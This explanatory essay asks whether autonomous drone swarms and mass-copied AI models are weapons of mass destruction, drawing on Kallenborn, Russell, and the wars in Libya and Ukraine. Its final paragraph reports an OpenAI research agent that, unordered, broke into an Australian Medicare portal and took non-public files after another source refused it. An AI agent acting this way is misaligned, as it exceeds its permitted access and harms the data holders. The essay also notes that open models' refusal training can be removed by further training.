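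The dispute over whether the film's drones are too precise for a ban is about definitions, since a treaty could prohibit weapons for their autonomy, however precise they are. Whether to add up the harm from separate units is also a question of definition. Of the assumptions on Scharre's list, only the one about defences bears on how destructive the weapons are. Whether terrorists can obtain them does not, since a nuclear bomb is a weapon of mass destruction even if no terrorist can obtain one.

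### Kallenborn's three tests

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, is the fullest attempt at the definitional question. Kallenborn first explained why existing definitions did not help. A list of weapon types gives no basis for including or excluding a new one. A definition by effect alone would include the airliners of 11 September 2001 and any chemical plant with enough poisonous gas. He also found the 1948 definition too loose, because the biological weapons on its list include ricin, best known for the murder of one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov.

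He therefore asked why governments treat WMD as a separate category, and found three reasons. WMD do more harm than other weapons, raise stronger moral objections, and hurt people in unusual ways. He applied these tests to drone swarms in general and to "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms", in which the drones move and choose targets by themselves.

**Degree of harm.** A swarm can pass any threshold of deaths, because its owner can always add drones. Kallenborn's example is 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. He admitted that a swarm with only one lightly armed drone would not pass, but argued that almost all recognised WMD also come in trivially small sizes. He suggested comparing swarms by a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. This score leaves out defences, so it would measure the harm a swarm could do if every drone got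 through.

Kallenborn had little evidence that swarms can grow without limit. According to him, the main obstacle is developing software that can coordinate so many drones. In a short version of the study for the Modern War Institute, he pointed to Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But the study notes that the drones in a similar light show at the 2018 Olympics followed programmed paths and did not communicate. The US military test he cites had 103 drones. The lack of evidence matters less because the harm from many drones can add up even if they do not communicate, and he extended his conclusion to any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties.

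The morality test is whether an attacker can spare civilians. Wind can carry gas or germs to people who were not targeted, and a nuclear explosion is too large to confine to soldiers. By Kallenborn's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 20,000 soldiers and at least 70,000 civilians. If human operators choose a swarm's targets, the swarm is morally like any other long-range weapon and does not resemble a WMD. A fully autonomous swarm does resemble one for now, because its software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The software has to distinguish a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and a man with a rifle may be a farmer. It also has to recognize when a soldier is too badly wounded to fight.

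Mobility adds to the danger. South Korea has an automated gun turret that can select its own targets, but it stands in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians. If it could drive, it might follow a target into a village. Communication between drones can also spread mistakes, as Kallenborn explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021). If one drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier and shares the error, 10,000 drones may repeat it.

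Recognised WMD kill by disease, poison or radiation, and the harm can continue long after the attack. They require special defences, such as vaccines, protective suits and radiation detectors. Drones kill with bullets and explosives, and Kallenborn found that autonomy does not change this.

The results depend on the type of swarm:

| Test | Humans choose the targets | Fully autonomous, cannot recognise civilians | Fully autonomous, recognises civilians reliably |
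|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | Like a WMD if large enough | Like a WMD if large enough | Like a WMD if large enough |
| Morality | Unlike a WMD | Like a WMD | Unlike a WMD |
| Method of action | Unlike a WMD | Unlike a WMD | Unlike a WMD |

Kallenborn concluded that drone swarms in general are not WMD but that armed, fully autonomous ones are. He did not explain why passing two of the three tests should be enough. The best defence of his conclusion is that some recognised WMD do not pass all three either. By his own account, radiological weapons cannot easily cause mass casualties, yet the UN has listed them as WMD since 1948. If a weapon can qualify without great destructive power, it is hard to insist that swarms must also kill in an unusual way. An opponent could still rely on the narrow reading of the 1948 list, under which the way a weapon kills determines whether it qualifies.

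The label would have some legal effect if states accepted it. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid states to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the ocean floor. Kallenborn recommended that the United States declare that these treaties apply to fully autonomous armed swarms, and that the restrictions in Resolution 1540 cover them too. States would also have to decide how large a swarm must be to qualify as a weapon of mass destruction. The two treaties would do little to protect cities, though, because an attacker doesn't need to keep drones in orbit or on the ocean floor.

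### Suited to mass killing, unsuited to deterrence

Kallenborn also examined whether swarms could serve the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD: deterrence, mass killing, assassination, and keeping an enemy out of an area. For each, he asked how much harm a swarm could do, what defences exist against it, how stealthy it is, and how long it can operate.

He expected swarms to be highly effective at mass killing, especially against unprotected people, including infantry as well as civilians. He warned that governments intent on genocide might want them, because cameras can detect visible signs of ethnicity and there is no taboo against swarms like the one against poison gas. Swarms would be poorly suited to assassination, since the victim is likely to see and hear them coming, and a single drone is easier to hide. Short battery life would limit how long small drones could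 hold an area.

Drone swarms would be much less useful than nuclear weapons as a strategic deterrent. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it will work, and defences against drones are widely available. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 systems for countering aerial drones, besides nets and ordinary anti-aircraft weapons. The effectiveness of these defences was uncertain. In a model of an attack on an American destroyer, eight drones were enough to overwhelm the ship's existing defences and score about four hits, although electronic jamming could considerably reduce that number.

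Defences would ruin drone swarms as a deterrent but would not rule out a massacre. A deterrent has to work against a well-defended enemy who expects it, while a mass murderer can choose an undefended crowd. A weak deterrent can still be a WMD. Kallenborn considered nuclear weapons the only WMD that are particularly good at deterring, so by his account chemical and biological weapons have the same shortcoming.

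Some critics told Kallenborn that only nuclear weapons should be called weapons of mass destruction. In the conversation for the Future of Life Institute, he agreed that drones could never match the largest hydrogen bombs, but he thought a million of them might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The critics' standard is flawed because it would also exclude chemical weapons, as would using only the atomic bomb as the benchmark for the 1948 clause.

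### Would artillery shells and bombers qualify?

If enough units make a weapon of mass destruction, almost any weapon can become one. The article on Portside gives the example of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which killers murdered some 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. A million artillery shells would also pass any threshold of deaths, so Kallenborn's harm test cannot exclude them. In the short version for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that various factors limit conventional weapons but hardly limit swarms. He did not name those factors.

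Russell's comparison with rifles supplies the missing factor, which is people. One can put rough numbers on it by dividing the deaths in an attack by the number of people who carried it out:

| Attack | Deaths | People who carried it out | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima, 1945 | about 140,000 | 12 aboard the aircraft | about 12,000 |
| Firebombing of Tokyo, 1945 | about 100,000 | about 3,000 aircrew | about 30 |
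| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | about 850,000 | perhaps 200,000 | about 4 |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | 5 who released the gas | about 3 |

The two air raids killed similar numbers of people, but deaths per attacker differed by a factor of about 400. A dozen people with 4,000 of the hypothetical devices described earlier would kill about 100 people per attacker, and with a million devices they would exceed the per-attacker figure for Hiroshima. This comparison is the best reply to the objection about shells and bombers, because a drone fleet can grow without adding crews as an artillery force must.

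Deaths per attacker would still be an awkward way to define a WMD. The sarin attack scores lower than the machetes, although sarin is a chemical weapon. The result also depends on who counts as an attacker. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and if they are included, the bomb no longer scores higher than the incendiaries. If only the aircrew counts, a modern bomber with a crew of five carrying cluster bombs might score rather high.

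A defender of Russell's argument should probably count everyone whose cooperation the attacker needs at the time of the attack, including mechanics and suppliers, but not the weapon's builders. Leaving out the builders makes sense for weapons that people can buy or steal, because a buyer or thief does not need the builders' consent. By this count, an air force would not be a weapon of mass destruction, since thousands of its members could refuse, defect or reveal the plan.

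Landmines, which also work without an operator, are the hardest case for this reply. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre recalled that many countries scattered mines from the air, and that millions remained after the fighting. Russell could answer that mines stay in place while drones search for targets, so people can avoid a marked minefield and a minefield kills slowly. These differences in speed and mobility are real, but his definition of scalability does not mention them.

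### When target recognition improves

By Kallenborn's moral test, a fully autonomous swarm would stop being a weapon of mass destruction if engineers gave it software that reliably tells soldiers from civilians. But the same improvement may well make the swarm deadlier, because drones that recognise people better also miss fewer of them. If each device's chance of success rose from 30% to 60%, the expected toll from 4,000 devices would double from 1,200 to 2,400.

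Kallenborn could reply that he did not base the label only on the number of deaths. If all 2,400 victims are enemy soldiers in battle, the attack may be lawful, and armies have often killed more in a day with conventional weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose arguments Kallenborn discusses, thinks robots could eventually become better than human soldiers at sparing civilians.

This reply works only if the owner wants to spare civilians. Software that can identify civilians can also target them, and Russell doubted that armies would always keep the "humanitarian setting" of their robots at 100%. The weapon's legal category would then depend on a setting that its owner can change between an inspection and an attack. Kallenborn recognised part of this difficulty. He suggested that inspectors could count armed drones, since people cannot control very large swarms by hand, and study the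 wreckage of drones that were shot down. Neither method would show whom the owner intended to attack.

Russell's version of the argument does not depend on how accurately the weapons identify targets, so a WMD label based on scale and autonomy would still apply as recognition improved. In 2022 he called the emphasis on accurate targeting misguided on both sides of the debate and said it matters more who uses the weapons, how often and against whom.

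The drawback is that it would also apply to a swarm that killed only soldiers, and some armies would consider such a swarm better than artillery. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for accepting this, since it forbids gas attacks even when every victim is a soldier.

### Choosing the victims

Scharre observes that the film's drones are precise, but the law of war requires attacks to discriminate, which means distinguishing soldiers from civilians. A drone that kills only members of one ethnic group breaks that rule. Attacks of this kind are already illegal with any weapon, and in the 2020 conversation for the Future of Life Institute, Scharre reported that some governments therefore see no value in a new treaty. However, the rule against indiscriminate weapons bans only those that nobody can direct at military targets, so it would not ban a precise drone.

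Selective weapons have some advantages. If an attack is going to happen anyway, killing one person is better than killing everyone in the street. A government could also program drones never to attack children, or to attack only the leaders of an armed group.

The best counterargument is that selective weapons make mass killing more tempting. Russell warned that a swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or all the members of a religious group, and leave the buildings intact. A nuclear bomb dropped on a mixed city would also kill the attacker's own supporters. Russell also feared that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing any obvious line. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, as some did when communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe. Scharre agreed in the Future of Life Institute conversation that autonomous weapons could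 free dictators from this check.

A selective weapon can kill more people overall than an indiscriminate one, even if each attack kills fewer, if governments are more willing to use it. Suppose an indiscriminate weapon would kill 100,000 people and a government would use it in one crisis out of a hundred, while a selective weapon would kill 30,000 and be used in one out of ten. The expected toll per crisis is 1,000 deaths for the indiscriminate weapon and 3,000 for the selective one. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but it is plausible that governments would use the selective weapon more often.

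This is a reason to control such weapons, but a weaker reason to call them WMD, since the killers in Rwanda also chose their victims and did so without WMD. It also puts Russell and Kallenborn at odds, because by the moral test swarms are wrong because they cannot discriminate, while Russell fears them because they can. Both could be right about the same swarm, since software that cannot tell a fighting soldier from a surrendering one may still recognise a person's sex, approximate age or visible ethnic features. A government could therefore use such a swarm for genocide even though an army could not lawfully use it near civilians.

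## What drones have done in Libya and Ukraine

The recent wars in Libya and Ukraine offer evidence on the predictions Russell and Scharre disagreed about. Libya is the standard example of autonomy because UN investigators described drones there that could attack without a link to an operator. The war in Ukraine is a better test of the claim about numbers, since Ukraine and Russia now make millions of armed drones a year.

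### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government attacked the army of Khalifa Haftar, an eastern commander who had besieged Tripoli. The *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report by independent experts who monitored UN sanctions on the country, covers the battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the key passage in a teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

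The Panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and to other loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and uses machine learning to classify objects. The Panel wrote that these autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to the operator. It called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

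The Panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary remote-controlled aircraft did the hunting, and a weapon programmed for autonomous attack can also fly under human control. The Independent noted that the Panel did not report whether anyone died in the incident. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that investigators found the remnants of a Kargu-2 in Libya, but wreckage shows only that the weapon was there. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously.

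It is clearer which side used the drone. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* attributes its use to forces loyal to the recognised government, although Live Science considered it unclear exactly who had deployed it. The Turkish state owns the manufacturer, STM, and backed that government, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). So Turkey almost certainly supplied the drone. A state arming its ally during a civil war is weak evidence that terrorists can obtain such drones.

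Even if a Kargu-2 did attack by itself, we would learn little about mass destruction from the episode. It would show that an army had let software choose a target, but nobody has suggested that thousands of drones took part or that many people died.

### Millions of drones and what they hit

The typical drone in the Ukraine war is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through video goggles and crashes into a target. A basic one cost about $400 to $500 in 2025. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's annual output at 10 million drones of all kinds, with a target of 20 million. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated Ukraine's 2026 output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів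 FPV-дронів*). The Ukrainian General Staff estimated that Russia planned to make more than 7 million.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry said it had video of every strike, but this is one side's count of its enemy's losses, and video doesn't always show whether a soldier survived.

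Drones probably cause about 80% of Russian casualties. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) puts the General Staff's running total of Russian losses from all weapons at about 1.21 million at the start of 2026 and 1.66 million on 30 November. Without the last five weeks, the increase is roughly 370,000 casualties, compared with 302,000 in a separate count of drone casualties. The two counts use different methods, so the 80% is approximate. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher figure of 95% from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, but that is the share of strikes, and many strikes hit vehicles or miss.

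These numbers also show roughly how lethal each drone is. At 10 million a year, Ukraine made about 27 drones for each Russian casualty. On a record day in November, its drone force reported hitting 806 soldiers and killing 295 of them, according to NV's *Ukraine’s drone forces report record 806 Russian troops hit in one day* (2026). If that proportion is typical, one Russian soldier died for about every 74 drones made.

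| | Invented device | Ukrainian drones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per unit | 0.3 | about 0.014 |
| Expected deaths from 4,000 units | 1,200 | about 54 |
| Units needed for 1,200 deaths | 4,000 | about 89,000 |

At $500 per drone, each death cost about $37,000, compared with $100 in *Slaughterbots*. The $37,000 figure somewhat overstates the cost of killing with drones, because many of the drones counted scout, carry supplies, attack vehicles or intercept other drones, and some are still in storage. The victims were also soldiers who expected an attack. Drones would kill far more efficiently in an unprotected crowd, though nobody knows by how much.

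*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Yet Russian casualties from drones stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 a month from January to September, with no clear trend. A change in Russian tactics may partly explain this. According to Firsov, Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 and now advances in groups of two to four, so each successful strike can hit fewer people.

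Russian losses then rose in the autumn. The drone force, a separate branch of the Ukrainian military, reported 13,468 soldiers hit in September and 20,002 in November. The General Staff's November figure for all weapons was 68,104, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026). Russian orders also contributed to the increase. In Rushton's *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (2026), a Ukrainian corps explains that Russian commanders could not call off failing attacks because their orders set fixed deadlines.

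If a little over a third of the casualties died, drones killed about 110,000 Russian soldiers in under ten months. That is not far below the death toll at Hiroshima, but these deaths came from tens of thousands of separate attacks along a front more than 1,000 kilometres long. Artillery has also killed on this scale in long wars without being classed as a weapon of mass destruction. The harm from one attack matters more to the WMD argument than the harm from a year of fighting.

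### Civilian casualties

UN human rights monitors verify civilian casualties one by one, so their figures are more reliable than either army's claims but are probably too low. From February 2022 to April 2025, the monitors attributed at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). That was about ten deaths a month. The monthly toll has since grown roughly sixfold, to 64 deaths in May 2026, according to the UN in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026), and 68 in October. For October, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) breaks the casualties down by weapon:

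| Weapon | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 |
| Glide bombs dropped by aircraft | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| All weapons, including others | 372 | 1,981 |

Short-range drones caused 19% of civilian casualties that month, down from about 30% in May, because missiles, long-range drones and bombs did more harm. Over the whole war, weapons of all kinds have killed almost 18,000 civilians and injured almost 58,000, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026).

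FPV drone pilots usually see their victims on a screen, but this has not reliably protected civilians. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by hunting civilians with drones around Kherson. Russell and Scharre both worried that autonomous weapons would remove the soldier who might refuse to fire, but the soldiers flying drones around Kherson carried out the attacks.

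Long-range drones are a closer test of Russell's argument, because they need no pilot in flight. Russia's Shahed drones fly to coordinates that their crew enters before launch, so they are scalable. They are not autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target. Some Russian attacks in 2025 used more than 500 missiles and long-range drones within a short period, according to the UN in Ukraine (2025). Hyatt (2026) reports that Russia launched over 3,500 drones, bombs and missiles in one week of November 2026.

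Attacks of this size have typically killed dozens of people at most. LB.ua's *ООН* (2026) reports that Russian attacks killed at least 33 people and injured 217 in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia over three days in early December 2026. UN monitors considered the strikes on Kyiv, many of them by drones in daylight, among the most intense since 2022 (Vivdych, *Three days of daylight drones*, 2026). In one of the deadliest single attacks on civilians in the war, bombs hit a school and its shelter in Komyshuvakha on 2 November 2026, and Ukrainian authorities counted 72 dead (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*, 2026).

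The toll per drone is low partly because Russia aims many of its drones at power stations and other infrastructure. Air defence also lowers the toll, so we cannot infer from the record what the same number of drones would do to an undefended crowd.

### How much the drones do by themselves

Most short-range drones still have a human pilot. In the most common form of autonomy, final guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. AI can help with navigation and target recognition under jamming, but it cannot yet fully replace the operator, according to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026).

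In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That was around half a percent of the roughly two million it acquired that year. The share has very likely grown, but neither Ukraine nor Russia has an obvious reason to publish it.

Fully autonomous attacks seem to be rare. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator carried out an attack near Bakhmut in 2024. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, calls his statements the only evidence so far that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers. Two soldiers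 for ten drones is 0.2 per drone, close to the invented device's 0.3, but one engineer's account of one attack is a poor basis for an estimate.

The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that this safeguard is an illusion because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine. He may well be right about the quality of human judgement, but an attacker still has to recruit an operator even if that person only approves the machine's choices, so the number of people needed doesn't fall.

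True swarms are in use, but they are small. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than 100 attacks. A typical attack involved three drones, which coordinated among themselves when each would strike, and the largest involved eight. Three people could run an operation that had previously needed nine, but that is still one person per drone in a typical attack. Larger swarms seem to be mostly planned. Powers mentions a British agreement with Ukraine to share battlefield data to develop them.

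A pilot can fly many drones one after another, so Ukraine did not need 10 million pilots for 10 million drones. A pilot who flies ten a day uses 1,000 in 100 days. But if 1,000 piloted drones have to attack in the same hour, they need roughly 1,000 pilots. Autonomy therefore matters most for a sudden attack, because it could let a force kill as many people in an afternoon as it would otherwise kill in months.

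### Jamming, nets and interceptors

Defences have worked much better than Russell expected in 2017, when he knew of no effective ones, but each has prompted a response. Radio jamming was the first defence to make a large difference. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Both armies responded with final guidance and with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Bondar reported that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. In the harm formula, this increase has the same effect as buying four to eight times as many drones.

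Both armies also hang nets over roads near the front, which supports Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire as a defense. A net can catch a drone or set it off at a distance, but the explosion may tear a hole that lets the next one through. Nets are practical over a supply road or a trench, but much less so over a whole city.

Weather can stop many drones at once. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone force's daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November 2026, when Russian troops advanced under fog. This is an example of the correlation problem, since fog affects every camera in the area, however many drones there are.

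Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones against long-range drones, and the interceptors are now cheaper than the drones they target. An interceptor costs less than $2,000, according to a Ukrainian foundation quoted by Powers, while estimates for a Shahed run to tens of thousands of dollars. According to UNITED24 Media, interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial kills and succeed up to 95% of the time with help from AI, though the average success rate is probably well below that.

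The interception rate varies from night to night. Ukraine shot down 90 of 101 drones on one night in October 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *At least 9 killed, 45 injured in Russian strikes across Ukraine* (2025). In late November 2026, РБК-Україна reported an attack by more than a hundred drones with almost 30 hits. If the interception rate in a 500-drone attack falls from 90% to 80%, the number that get through doubles from 50 to 100. Doubling the number of drones has the same effect, as long as the defenders don't run out of interceptors.

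These defences protect a country at war that has spent years building them. Few cities elsewhere have interceptor crews on duty, and a surprise attack could be over before anyone organised a response.

### The raid on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, in an operation it called Spiderweb. It had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. The drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The roofs then opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. One of the bases is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

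Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. US officials thought about 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. At $2,000 each, which is a high estimate, the 117 drones would have cost $234,000. Even if the damage was a tenth of what Ukraine claimed, it was about 3,000 times that sum, though this excludes the cost of the trucks and 18 months of preparation. Russia's defence ministry reported no casualties.

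Spiderweb weakened the argument that small drones are too short-ranged to be a serious threat. The weapons Russell describes would have to be launched close to their victims, but Ukraine showed that a well-organised group can truck more than a hundred drones undetected to launch sites near its targets, which could include a stadium.

But the operation still depended on people. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot, working remotely over mobile phone networks, and software took over only when a drone lost its signal. The raid's effect also came from the value of its targets. If each of the 117 drones had instead killed five people in a crowd, 585 people would have died, more than in most terrorist attacks but about a ninth of the toll at Halabja.

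### What would count as evidence

The strongest claim about drone swarms is that one actor could kill thousands of people in a single attack. An actual attack of that kind would prove it. Several less terrible developments would make it more credible:

- a military trial in which one controller launches thousands of drones that find their own targets, with a hit rate that holds up as the number grows;
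- an army that buys autonomous antipersonnel drones in far greater numbers than its crews could fly;
- an armed group that obtains thousands of such drones without a state's help.

No single drone attack in Libya or Ukraine is publicly known to have come near the death toll of the chemical attack at Halabja. This is some evidence against the claim that cheap drones make it easy to kill thousands of civilians in an afternoon. Russia has many drones and has repeatedly attacked civilians, so if it were easy, one might expect to have seen something closer to it. The war in Ukraine also counts against the cruder idea that large numbers of drones are enough on their own. Russia and Ukraine have made millions of drones, with large amounts of foreign money on Ukraine's side and a steady supply of parts on both, without any known attack on that scale.

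However, nobody has tried the attack that Russell described. It would need thousands of drones that choose their own victims, launched together at unprotected people. Russia's mass attacks use large numbers without autonomous targeting, the attack near Bakhmut used autonomous targeting with only ten drones, and most short-range drones are used against dispersed soldiers. The use of drones in Libya and Ukraine therefore cannot refute a prediction about what Russell's attack would do.

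The remaining obstacles also differ in kind. Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous attacks is a policy that a government could change in a day, and software can spread quickly once it works. An attacker would still have to obtain thousands of armed drones, and buying, storing and transporting them would give police and intelligence services more chances to notice.

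## AI models that can be copied and run in large numbers

An attacker who uses AI models needs only one file and enough computing power to run thousands of copies, with no stockpile of drones to hide.

### What a copy costs

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting billions of weights until the output is good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Copying the resulting file of weights costs almost nothing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of one openly available Chinese model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as about 119 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in about 16 minutes.

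*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an AI agent with access to its own weights file could copy it and start a new instance, but that this would not lead to Darwinian evolution because the copies would be identical. A virus mutates as it multiplies, and some mutations help it spread or escape a vaccine. Copies of a model cannot adapt in that way unless someone retrains them.

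Each copy needs computing power for as long as it runs. Air and colleagues ran the 119-gigabyte model on two high-end AI chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and smaller Qwen models on a single older chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. One person can start a thousand copies of a smaller model. With one chip per copy, running them would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, about as much as 50 to 100 basic FPV drones. The cost would probably be lower, since several copies can usually share a chip.

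Computing power is the remaining limit on how many copies someone can run. A thousand AI chips is a large order, and a cloud company can ask what the customer wants them for or switch them off. The strongest models also need much more hardware per copy. But the limit is weakening for smaller models, because the smaller Qwen models can already run on top consumer graphics cards.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

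OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their best models' weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it held back full automated access and reserved high-risk security work for vetted professionals, as Fortune (2026) reported.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it without contacting the developer, and deleting the original does not affect the other copies. The developer also cannot fix a dangerous model by releasing an update, because people who want the dangerous ability have no reason to install it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem either, since users can remove that training by training the model further, as Air and colleagues note.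 The developer of a closed model loses the same options if someone steals its weights.

Restricting access to a closed model therefore gains time. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that withholds a dangerous hacking ability may give defenders about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability and keep it.

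### Cyber attacks in tests and in practice

In tests, AI models have become very good at breaking into computers. UK AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks they can complete alone has been doubling every few months. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. According to a security vendor's blog, Penligent's *GPT-6 Astra Zero-Day*, OpenAI later said GPT-6 Astra had found previously unknown flaws in controlled tests and used two of them to break into well-protected systems. The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expect such models to transform both attack and defence, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*.

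Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, allow a comparison between this ability and actual harm. The security firms Calif and Wiz found the flaws with help from several AI systems, and PHP's maintainers released patches in October 2026, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026). In some circumstances, an attacker could use the flaws to run commands on someone else's server. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that over 22.6 million exposed installations were potentially at risk.

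According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the lead was short, since Amazon recorded attacks on its decoy servers about four days before the public disclosure. Millions of attempts followed soon after the disclosure.

The known damage was small by comparison:

- The security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful intrusions by 29 October, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.
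- Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese attacker who began with a list of 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24. In 22 of these the attacker did nothing beyond leaving a way back in.
- Attackers reached password data at a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).
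- Arghire reported on 30 October that attacks on WordPress, the most widely used website software, had all failed.

There are no known deaths. More breaches will probably emerge, since companies often take weeks or months to confirm them. Several organisations caused some of the disruption themselves by taking their websites offline to install the patches.

In the harm formula, *N* was in the millions and *p* was tiny, partly because installations differ and most attackers had to tailor the attack to each type of target. Copying AI models could matter most here. Tailoring used to require a skilled person for each target, but a thousand AI agents can each work on a different one. There are early signs of this. Dream found that its attacker had installed Anthropic's coding agent and used two Chinese models, and the break-in at the European body also showed signs of AI agents.

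Defenders can run copies of a model too, but finding flaws is only part of their work. In an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software, only about half the time went into finding bugs, according to Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits.

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had ordered an attack. The agent was researching medical spending and running without the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved public and non-public files from the portal after failing to get non-public data from an Australian institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

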